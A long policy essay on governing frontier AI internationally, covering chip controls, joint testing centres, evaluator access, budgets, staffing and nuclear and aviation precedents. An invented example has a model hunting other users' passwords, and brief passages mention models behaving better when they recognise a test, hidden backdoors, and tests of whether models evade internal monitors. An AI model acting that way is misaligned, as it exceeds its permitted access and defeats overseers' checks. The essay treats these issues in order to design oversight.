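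The design depends on controlling access to chips, which gives international standards some force without a world government. A company that broke its government's rules could lose the right to gather enough chips for a frontier training run. A country that refused the agency's checks couldn't import chips, while members of the partnership would get the newest ones first. Stockpiling wouldn't help for long, since better chips soon replace each generation.

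However, the chip agreement has the least force over the United States, which has the leading labs. The United States designs the best AI chips and could hardly be expected to deny them to its own labs. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making the chips, but Belfield doubts that East Asian allies would defy a country they rely on for defence against China. The agreement could therefore discipline a small country that wanted to shelter unregulated labs much more easily than it could discipline the United States.

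### Ranking private, national and allied projects

Belfield compares the partnership with a project run by a private company and one run by a single government. The table ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure (it resists theft) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
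| Safe (it tests thoroughly before using a model) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (it doesn't drive a race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (it doesn't provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The columns add up to 16 for the private project, 16 for the national one and 10 for the allied one. The allied project has clearly the best total, but it comes last on feasibility, and a simple total treats all seven properties as equally important.

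Suppose feasibility counts *w* times as much as each other property. The allied project then scores 7 + 3*w* and the private project 15 + *w*. They tie when *w* is 4, so anyone who gives feasibility more than four times the weight of each other property should prefer the private project. That isn't an extreme view, since a project that never starts can't be safe or peaceful.

Three rows (non-adversarial, peaceful and not prone to misuse) also have identical ranks. The first two overlap a good deal, because a project that frightens other governments encourages them to race and to threaten force. If all three count as one property, the totals become 12, 10 and 8, and the allied project's advantage shrinks. Ranks also don't show the size of each gap, so the table would look the same whether an allied project were slightly safer than a national one or far safer.

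A bigger problem is that the ranking doesn't include a private lab that a competent regulator already supervises, which is the alternative the partnership would have to improve on. Private projects get low marks because companies have weak security, compete under commercial pressure and don't pay for the risks they impose on others, but Belfield's own domestic rules are supposed to reduce these problems.

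The allied project's first-place ranking for legitimacy is also debatable. According to the paper, the US government would make the main decisions after informing or consulting its allies. The computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could threaten to withdraw, but they would probably have to leave the computers behind. Belfield reasonably argues that the need to keep partners in the project would still lead to more debate than a secret national project would have. But that need is a weaker check than the broad consent Brundage wants for a merged project's biggest decisions.

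### How the partnership would replace private labs

At first, Belfield's institutions would work alongside private labs. Regulators would supervise the labs, and the partnership would train one pilot model with some of them. The partnership could use the pilot to show what thorough risk assessment, testing and security look like, giving regulators a standard to apply elsewhere.

In the fourth phase, if the pilot and its successors went well, the partnership would absorb most or all of the remaining frontier projects. Governments would still allow companies to train their own frontier models, but chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies could join, build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models. They would get older chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation.

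A company that wanted to stay independent would face something close to a ban. The two efforts would therefore start side by side, but the partnership would eventually replace most national oversight. National regulators would still oversee smaller models and the organisations licensed to run the partnership's models. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power, but argues that rising costs may do so anyway.

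In the last phase, the partnership would negotiate with adversaries, mainly China, without admitting them. It could show them redacted risk assessments or accept some inspections to reassure them that it wasn't preparing an attack.

Governments could follow the plan through the domestic rules, the agency and even a pilot, but stop before the chip sales that would force companies to join. Anyone who wants both efforts to continue permanently should favor stopping there. The earlier phases are useful on their own, and even if no merger followed, a successful pilot would be evidence for joint research and testing.

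### What has changed since 2024

Belfield expected domestic regulation to grow steadily from existing rules. In the United States, those rules rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The US government now controls releases by informal approval. In July 2026, after the government's abrupt moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that it was regulating AI without transparent rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith*. An international agency can't easily harmonise a national standard with others if the government keeps that standard secret.

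The paper's compute threshold has also lost support. Belfield saw governments settling on about 10²⁶ training operations, but the EU's AI Act uses a tenth of that, and the White House's June order relies on classified tests of what a model can do. Regulators can't use such tests to decide which training runs to check in advance.

Belfield assumed that a company would do frontier training runs only once or twice a year, so checking them would take little work. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. A company can make a new model by training an existing one further, so Belfield may still be roughly right about the largest runs. But a regulator that must approve every release has far more work than Belfield expected.

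Companies have proved richer than the paper assumed. Belfield predicted that a computing cluster would eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so that building one would mean "betting the company", and that this might push governments to share the cost. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 alone at about $220 billion for Amazon and up to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Although not all of that is for AI, companies can evidently keep spending at levels that were supposed to drive them out, which removes one of their main reasons to join a partnership.

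The chip controls have been less stable than Belfield expected. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved customers in China. Belfield had judged smuggling to be relatively small, but at a Senate hearing a year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). The US government has also used export controls to restrict who may use finished models, which Belfield didn't foresee.

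Other assumptions have held up better. Only about five companies still lead the field, and they still need enormous data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). Chips therefore remain a plausible source of leverage. The partnership has held up worst, because companies don't need its money and the US government has found another way to restrain them.

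### Plans from Microsoft and the EU's advisers

Two proposals from late 2026 divide the work more modestly. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), released on 8 December, calls for companies to evaluate their own models, qualified outsiders to assess them, and governments to test for the most serious risks. The law would require a government test before the release of any model that defines the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that the plan would let officials halt releases by mid-2027.

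Microsoft also wants legislators to agree in advance how a government may respond as dangers grow. Officials could first demand more information or tests, then attach conditions to a model's use, and finally restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control. It proposes graduated limits on AI that does AI research without meaningful human direction. Dangerous systems would need a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause, isolate or shut them down.

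According to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, the executives' message was that "The AI sector will not save itself." Microsoft has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated because it builds AI models, rents computing power to other developers, and can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small company can. It wants governments to build on standards that industry is already developing, though officials would still make the final decisions. A joint research centre could check whether those standards work before regulators adopt them.

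The international part of Microsoft's framework is meant to make national systems compatible. Governments would agree on how to specify a test, what counts as evidence and who is qualified to run an evaluation. They would hold joint testing exercises and recognise each other's assessments where the methods were equivalent. They would also describe incidents in the same terms, name a contact for emergencies and practise responding together.

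This would bring many of the benefits of shared science without a new laboratory. Britain and Germany already intend their joint work on AI security to contribute to a wider international effort, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. But someone has to write the common tests and revise them as models change. The framework's executive summary gives that work to governments without naming a joint body to do it. A small permanent centre would be better able to keep the tests up to date than officials who meet a few times a year.

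Two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, took a similar view in a joint statement on 16 November. The Commission called the joint statement an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, urges the EU to enforce its AI Act and not to weaken existing law under outside pressure. It would let low-risk uses of AI develop quickly but require stronger tests and human oversight for highly autonomous systems and decisions that are hard to reverse.

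The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate models independently of the companies that build them. They call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting, learning from near misses and international cooperation. Their advice supports the view that regulators need scientific help as well as legal powers.

But the advisers also want Europe to be independent of "non-European actors" and to strengthen its technological sovereignty. A testing centre that EU countries ran together would satisfy both aims. A centre that relied on American staff or computers might produce better tests but would leave Europe more dependent. Both the advisers and Microsoft put binding law first and treat cooperation as support for it, so neither plan offers much backing for a partnership that builds frontier models.

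### An invented example, from notice to release

In this invented example, the country of Arden has one frontier developer, Kestrel, and a regulator that can demand tests and block releases. Arden and eleven other countries fund a Joint Safety Centre, which does research but has no legal powers. Kestrel wants to build a model called K5.

1. *Notice, January.* Kestrel tells the regulator that K5 will exceed the compute threshold and submits a security plan. Using the centre's published checklist, the regulator finds that Kestrel's test network shares a login system with its offices. It refuses to let training begin until Kestrel separates them.

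2. *Training, February to April.* Data centre reports let the regulator check that Kestrel is using about as much computing power as it declared. Government testers also examine unfinished versions of K5. In April one of them sees the model get stuck on a programming task and start searching for other users' passwords. No existing test measures how often a model does this.

3. *A new test, May and June.* The regulator sends the centre a description of the incident and arranges structured access to K5, so that researchers can study the model without receiving a copy. They design 60 kinds of task that a model could finish more easily by using a forbidden password. They try the tasks on older models first, and institutes in two other countries repeat the work to see whether they get the same results.

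4. *A limit, June.* The centre calculates what a clean result would prove. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hundred clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. Whether one in 1,000 is safe enough is a political question, so the regulator, which answers to Arden's parliament, sets the limit.

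5. *Release, July to September.* Arden's law already lets the regulator demand extra tests of a particular model, so it doesn't have to wait for a new general rule. K5 fails 12 of 3,000 trials. Kestrel retrains it and blocks its access to passwords that a task doesn't require. The new version passes 3,000 fresh trials that Kestrel hasn't seen. The regulator approves the release, on condition that Kestrel reports any similar incident within three days.

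6. *A binding rule, July to December.* The centre publishes its test, but publication obliges nobody to use it. The regulator proposes making the test compulsory and invites comments for 60 days. A smaller developer shows that two kinds of task penalise harmless behaviour, and the centre corrects them. The regulator then issues the final rule under a power that parliament has given it to update technical standards. From January every frontier developer that sells in Arden must pass. Four other member countries adopt the test through their own procedures and accept Arden's results, an arrangement known as mutual recognition.

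The numbers in the fourth step apply only to situations like those in the trials, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The centre would therefore have to keep changing the tasks and comparing trial results with incidents after release.

Arden's regulator also has unusually strong powers. A regulator that saw models only shortly before release would have found the password problem later, and would have missed it if Kestrel had kept K5 for internal use. If the centre had needed a year instead of two months, the regulator would have had to choose between a long delay and a restricted release without the test.

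The regulator could also have ignored the centre's work. Arden's parliament could guard against this by giving the regulator 90 days to either propose a rule based on each new test or publish its reasons for refusing. The EU already has part of this arrangement under the AI Act, which lets a scientific panel of independent experts formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, though the Commission decides how to respond. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

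## Could an international project get the models, computing power and staff it needs?

In the Arden example, the Joint Safety Centre had access to K5, computers for its experiments, and researchers who could design a new test in two months. A real centre would need the same things, and a handful of companies have most of them.

Supporters of a modest project think it could get what it needs, because studying a model costs far less than building one. Critics doubt that it would have models worth studying. Chatham House points out that a safety body studying other people's models probably wouldn't control the most capable systems, so it would rely on what companies told it and learn about new problems late. Good researchers might then prefer to work elsewhere. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* adds that a new lab building its own models would start generations behind.

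### Kinds of access to a model

An outsider can use a model through an interface, study its inner workings while the developer keeps control of it, or hold a copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do at three depths of access.

With *black-box* access, evaluators give the model questions or tasks and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. A developer may also supply a version without safety training, or switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. This access is enough to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack and to look for ways around its safeguards. But evaluators can't try every possible input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

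*Grey-box* access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These help testers measure rare behaviour. If a model picks a forbidden option once in 10,000 times, a tester who only reads answers needs about 10,000 attempts to see it once, while a tester who can read the probability may need only one. Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

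With *white-box* access, researchers can see and change all the signals inside a model as it works. They can look for internal signs that it is lying, or alter a signal and see how the model's behaviour changes. These methods have exposed dangerous behaviour that question-and-answer tests missed. A developer can allow much of this work through a controlled interface or on its own premises, so even in-depth research doesn't always require a copy of the weights.

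A project that held a model's weights could work without anyone's permission. It could repeat an experiment years later, even if the company had withdrawn the model, and let other scientists check the result. Companies are unlikely to give a multinational body copies of their best models, partly because they fear theft, but anyone can download an open-weight model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps.

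A research centre would have models worth studying. Researchers could, for example, use a six-month-old model to develop a method for detecting deception, then check later whether it worked on newer models. But they can't determine whether an unreleased model is dangerous by studying an old one, so the centre would need a company's cooperation for that.

An international project would also need enough time with each model. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. Evaluators also benefit from background information, such as what the company left out of the training data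 and how its own tests went. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide what access outsiders get. Access to a model's internals, or to source code and training data, is rare.

### What the UK institute has managed

AISI shows how much a public body can do by agreement with AI companies. The British government set it up in 2023, and AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of research. It has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

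*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of AISI's hardest cyber evaluation so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model has to compromise. In earlier tests AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but in this one it did not. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

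Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. So the test doesn't show that either Astra model could break into a well-defended company unnoticed.

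AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published its own safety assessment of the model on 17 November. Charnock and colleagues class using a model without safeguards as black-box access. A government body that has prepared its test beforehand can therefore learn something important about a new model in four days without seeing inside it.

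The evaluation also shows that a centre with only older models could underestimate what AI can do. A team limited to OpenAI's July release would have concluded that AI couldn't beat this network.

AISI has worked more closely with companies on some subjects. One of its teams attacks the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally, to test whether a misbehaving model could evade them. Companies seem willing to show more to testers they know, so a new institution may get less access than AISI does.

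### Would companies give a multinational body the same access?

The closest precedent is an April 2024 agreement between the British and American AI safety institutes to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

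Companies have a practical reason to extend this to more countries. Each outside evaluation takes up their staff's time, and one good joint test would take less of it than ten national ones. Chatham House suggests that an international body might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single lab can do.

But Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, and a larger membership would include governments that American companies and officials trust less. Companies that want to help may also not be free to do so. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in the summer, it treated access to the models as an export. Under a similar order, a company would need the US government's permission before helping a multinational team.

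A small group of allied institutes would most likely get black-box access, on terms much like AISI's. A project would probably need a regulator's help to get deeper access. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand technical access for them, including to source code. The Commission could appoint a joint centre's researchers as those experts. Chatham House doubted in 2024 that companies' voluntary promises of access would mean much without legal requirements, and the Commission's powers would address that concern within Europe.

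### How public budgets compare with the companies' spending

Amazon and Alphabet plan about $425 billion of capital spending in 2026. Fortune's October figures put Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion, for a total of about $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. The table shows how quickly the four companies would spend the equivalent of several public budgets, with euros converted at $1.14.

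| Budget | In dollars | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money for AISI (£120 million) | $161 million | 2 hours |
| European Future AI Lab's starting funds (just over €1 billion) | $1.1 billion | 14 hours |
| EU offer towards seven AI gigafactories (€10 billion) | $11.4 billion | 6 days |
| Centre for Future Generations' estimate for a world-class developer over three years (€30–35 billion) | $34–40 billion | 17–20 days |

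The British figure comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which reported it in October.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies need most of their data centres to serve customers. A fairer comparison is with the cost of one leading training run, which the Oxford blueprint puts at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If a GPU costs $2–3 an hour to rent, the European lab's yearly 100 million GPU-hours are worth $200–300 million. Even if the lab used them all on a single run, that would be only about half the cost of the leading run of 2025, and less than 5% of the projected cost for 2028.

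A lab intended to compete with the leading companies would need far more computing power. Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (2024) that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to match those companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two GPUs, so their lab would have had about 35 times the roughly 11,400 GPUs that the European lab can run continuously.

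### What safety research needs

Most safety research needs much less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $168 in model use, so 12 such runs would cost about $2,000. The main expense was the five months of skilled work beforehand. Research on a model's internals needs its own hardware, but many large open-weight models fit on one or two servers with eight GPUs each. With 11,400 GPUs, a centre could run several hundred such experiments at once.

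These costs will probably rise. AISI found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a tester on a tight budget may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. To find out why training makes a model deceptive, researchers have to train many versions of it on different data. They can begin with small models, but somebody eventually has to repeat the important experiments on large ones. A public centre might have to ask a company to run those.

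Companies sometimes offer public bodies resources as well as access. The British government is putting £100 million into a new biosecurity lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Similar contributions could let a joint project do considerably more with its own budget. But a project that got two-thirds of its resources from the companies it studied would find it hard to publish a result they disliked.

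### Hiring researchers without emptying the labs

AISI also provides the best evidence on hiring. It reported that between October 2023 and February 2024 it recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and brought in 23 researchers. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near OpenAI and Anthropic. Reddel and Pataki credit such success partly to well-known scientists who attract others, such as Geoffrey Irving at AISI and Paul Christiano at the US institute.

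AISI hired these people for much less than the companies pay. Most technical offers in its 2025 job advertisements were between £65,000 and £145,000, and a senior researcher at a leading lab can earn several times that. Some people evidently accept less money to work on public safety, especially if they can study unreleased models from several companies. A centre without that access would lose one of its best ways to attract staff.

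There is little evidence on how long staff stay. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director in December 2025, but by November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A change of leadership within a year matters to an institute that relies on good relations with companies, but it doesn't show whether ordinary researchers are leaving.

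Critics worry both that a public project couldn't attract good researchers and that it would take them from the labs. These worries can't both come true, because the project would harm the labs only if it recruited well. Suppose a centre hired 200 researchers and half of them came from the five leading labs. Each lab would lose 20 people on average, a small loss for a company with thousands of employees but a large one if they all came from a safety team of 100. The people most willing to take a pay cut for safety work are also likely to be the ones arguing for caution inside a company.

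A project can avoid some of this by funding researchers in their current jobs. AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme with £27 million from several funders, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. Grants can bring in mathematicians and computer scientists who have never worked at an AI company, which may increase the number of safety researchers. Grants are less suitable for testing unreleased models, which requires a secure team in one place.

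Politics may also get in the way, because governments that pay for a joint lab usually want part of it on their own territory. The International Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has since changed its name, recommended a single site for staff and between one and five for computers. Computers can be spread across sites fairly cheaply, but the project would lose much of the benefit of pooling experts if it divided its staff among seven capitals.

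### Whether a project would arrive in time

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

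If they are right, most joint projects would be late. The European lab would have only six to nine months between its planned start and the end of 2027. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to build. But Chatham House notes that an AI centre can grow much faster because it can add GPUs in stages.

Testing institutes can be set up much faster. AISI began testing models before release within months of its creation, using staff and methods inherited from an earlier government taskforce. A joint institute that borrowed people from existing national ones could probably start as quickly, but it may still fall behind. AISI had expected the Zero Energy network to stay difficult for much longer, but two models beat it the first time AISI used it.

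The forecasts don't make slower projects pointless, because a 35–65% chance that something happens before 2028 also means a 35–65% chance that it doesn't. The forecasters also moved their dates by years in a single update. Before that update, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029. Because the dates can change this much, governments shouldn't base all their plans on them.

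AI that does research would also change what a centre needs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that price, a thousand AI agents running nonstop for a year would cost roughly $96 million, less than half of the European lab's annual budget if its starting funds were spread over five years. A centre could use good models to make up for some of its missing staff, but it would then depend even more on companies letting it use their best models and on having people who can check the results.

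### Which projects could get what they need

| | Models | Computing power | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Yes, by agreement, for short tests | Yes | Yes, if it stays small | Months, if it grows out of national institutes |
| Safety research centre | Open models now; the newest ones only with legal backing | Enough for most work | Probably | A year or more |
| New public frontier lab | Its own, but well behind the best | No, on present budgets | Doubtful | Probably too slow |
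| Merger of existing labs | Yes, if they join | Yes, if they join | Yes, if they join | Unknown, because a political agreement has to come first |

The critics' objections therefore hold for a new frontier lab but mostly not for a testing institute. A research centre falls in between, and its prospects depend more on access than on money.

A company could improve the project's chances of getting the models it needs by giving a multinational team grey-box access to an unreleased model for 20 working days. An American export order against such a team would be strong evidence that the project is unlikely to get them. A decision by the leading labs to keep their best models for internal use would also be strong evidence of this, because AISI's arrangements mostly concern models that companies intend to release.

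To be a credible competitor, a new public lab would need a firm commitment of tens of billions of euros for computing power. The research centre's modest budget would no longer be enough if methods developed on small or older models regularly failed on new ones.

National institutes could provide better evidence on staffing at almost no cost by publishing how many researchers join and leave each year, where they come from and where they go next. If most recruits came from the labs' safety teams, governments would have good reason to rely on grants and temporary postings. There would be little reason to worry about leaving the labs short of staff if most recruits came from universities.

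## Would the two efforts help or hinder each other?

Even a joint project with enough models, computers and staff could hinder national regulators. It could hire their experts, compete with the companies they supervise, or give legislators a reason to delay regulation. It could also make good regulation cheaper. Whether it helps more than it hinders depends mostly on how governments set it up, and older industries have already tried several possible arrangements.

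### Sharing the cost of a test

Designing a good test takes far more work than running it, as the UK institute found when it spent five months on Zero Energy. If ten countries each built something similar, they would need about 50 months of work in total. If they shared one design, they would need about five, and each country could still run the test itself. Sharing would save most of the work without requiring any government to trust another's results.

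The drawback is that regulators who share a test also share its mistakes. If ten regulators based release decisions on a test with a setup error like Zero Energy's, that error could distort all ten decisions. A joint project should therefore pay a second team to look for faults in each test before regulators rely on it, which would use up part of the saving.

### Why strict rules are hard to adopt alone

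Common standards could also make governments less tempted to use looser rules to attract companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic worries that if careful developers paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

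A small example shows the problem. Suppose Arden and a neighbour, Brenn, each have a frontier developer and must choose between strict and loose rules. All the numbers are invented:

- Each country that adopts strict rules makes both countries safer, which is worth 4 points to each of them.
- Strict rules cost the country that adopts them 2 points in testing and delays.
- If only one country is strict, business worth 4 points moves from it to the other.

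A joint project then halves the burden of strict rules by supplying ready-made tests. If both countries have strict rules, it also gives each of them computing time and early warnings worth 2 points.

| Arden's rules | Brenn's rules | Points without a project | Points with a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Arden 6, Brenn 6 | Arden 9, Brenn 9 |
| Strict | Loose | Arden −2, Brenn 8 | Arden −1, Brenn 8 |
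| Loose | Strict | Arden 8, Brenn −2 | Arden 8, Brenn −1 |
| Loose | Loose | Arden 0, Brenn 0 | Arden 0, Brenn 0 |

Without a project, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather they both had strict rules than both had loose ones. But Arden does 2 points better with loose rules whatever Brenn does, and the same is true for Brenn, so both choose loose rules and get nothing.

With the project, Arden gets 9 points for matching a strict Brenn and only 8 for undercutting it. The cheaper tests alone wouldn't be enough, because without the membership benefits Arden would get only 7 points for matching Brenn. Arden would still lose a point if only it were strict, so its choice now depends on what it expects Brenn to do. If Brenn will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules are better for Arden when 9*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p*, or when *p* is above one half.

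The project doesn't stop business from moving to the country with looser rules. If that business were worth 10 points instead of 4, a country that undercut its neighbour would get 14, and the membership benefits would have to exceed 7 points to deter this. A government that expects AI to bring military dominance might value that business even more highly. The project also can't ensure that Brenn enforces its law, so Brenn could pass strict rules, collect the benefits and never inspect anyone.

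A penalty would address the temptation more directly. If a country lost 3 points for undercutting, it would get 5 instead of 8, and strict rules would be the better response to a strict neighbour even without a project. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose are a penalty of this kind.

Real governments and companies sometimes do better than the table suggests, because others copy whoever moves first. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them. But publishing a framework takes relatively little effort. For more demanding measures, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some commitments conditional on other developers doing the same. Its argument for this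 approach is partly self-interested, since it benefits from having fewer unconditional obligations, but its behaviour fits the table.

### When the regulator also promotes the industry

A government that funds an AI lab has a stake in that lab's success and its rivals' failure, even though it regulates them all. Its officials might excuse the lab from a difficult test, delay a rival's release, or give it information from a rival's confidential safety report. Even if they did none of this, a company that failed a test could plausibly accuse them of it.

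Europe already has a mild form of this conflict, because the European Commission both enforces the AI Act against frontier developers and supports the European Future AI Lab. The lab is still too small to threaten anyone, so this is a good time to settle who will supervise it.

The best-known precedent is American nuclear power. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would slow the industry's growth, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak.

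The AEC first tried to solve the problem internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different location in 1963, but the criticism continued. In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the agency, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in their official history. By then, the NRC says, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs.

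The AEC had held both jobs for 20 years, so governments shouldn't expect to correct such an arrangement quickly. Separating the jobs also didn't prevent accidents. In March 1979, four years after the NRC began work, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC then focused much more on operator training and on small equipment failures that could lead to severe accidents. Independence let the NRC be strict, but it still had to learn which risks called for strictness. The 1974 law had at least given it its own research office.

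American aviation later went through a similar change. Until 1996, the law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

A government with its own frontier lab would have a stronger conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had, because it would be regulating its direct competitors, whereas the AEC encouraged an industry made up largely of private electricity companies. A lab shared by seven countries would create less conflict than the comparison with the AEC suggests, because each country would have only part of the stake and regulators in other countries would have none. A public research centre that sold no models would create much less conflict than either kind of lab.

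### Research and inspection under one treaty

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows that one organisation can support both joint research and enforcement. Its scientists work in joint laboratories, and its inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays where its owners say it is. National regulators, not Euratom's inspectors, license the reactors.

The inspectors have authority over companies. In 1990, the European Commission put a German fuel plant under outside administration for four months after the plant mistakenly shipped nuclear material to the United States. The research side helps the inspectors, for example by analysing samples at a laboratory inside the French reprocessing plant at La Hague.

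Euratom's joint research has fared worse than its inspections. Member governments wanted their own reactor industries to succeed, and by the end of the 1960s they couldn't agree on a long-term research programme. The laboratories had to run on short-term budgets, and in the 1970s they moved part of their work to other subjects. The inspections continued because they didn't require members to choose a winning reactor. An AI project would probably last longer if it began with tests that every member's regulator needs. Members that each wanted their own company to win might not agree for long on which models a joint lab should build.

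Euratom's inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because uranium, unlike an AI model, can't be copied. The Euratom Treaty exempts material that members set aside for defence. Frontier AI models are useful to both companies and armed forces, so a similar exemption could remove the most dangerous systems from inspection.

Sharing experts, as Euratom does at La Hague, would partly address the worry that a joint project would weaken regulators by hiring away their staff. If a better-paying international centre had hired ten of the UK institute's 30 or so technical researchers in 2024, the loss could have ended whole lines of testing. The centre could instead borrow researchers on temporary postings with a guaranteed return. Ministers' time is harder to share, since the same few officials would negotiate the project's treaty and steer a domestic bill through parliament.

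### International standards and national enforcement

Supporters of running both efforts want to divide the work on AI roughly as international aviation does. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO can't ground an aircraft. National regulators certify aircraft and supervise airlines, and countries generally recognise each other's certificates that meet the minimum standards.

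Mutual recognition avoids much repeated work, but it also spreads one regulator's mistakes. In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days after China. European regulators did their own review before they let it fly again. Governments that try mutual recognition for AI tests should keep the same freedom to withdraw it within days.

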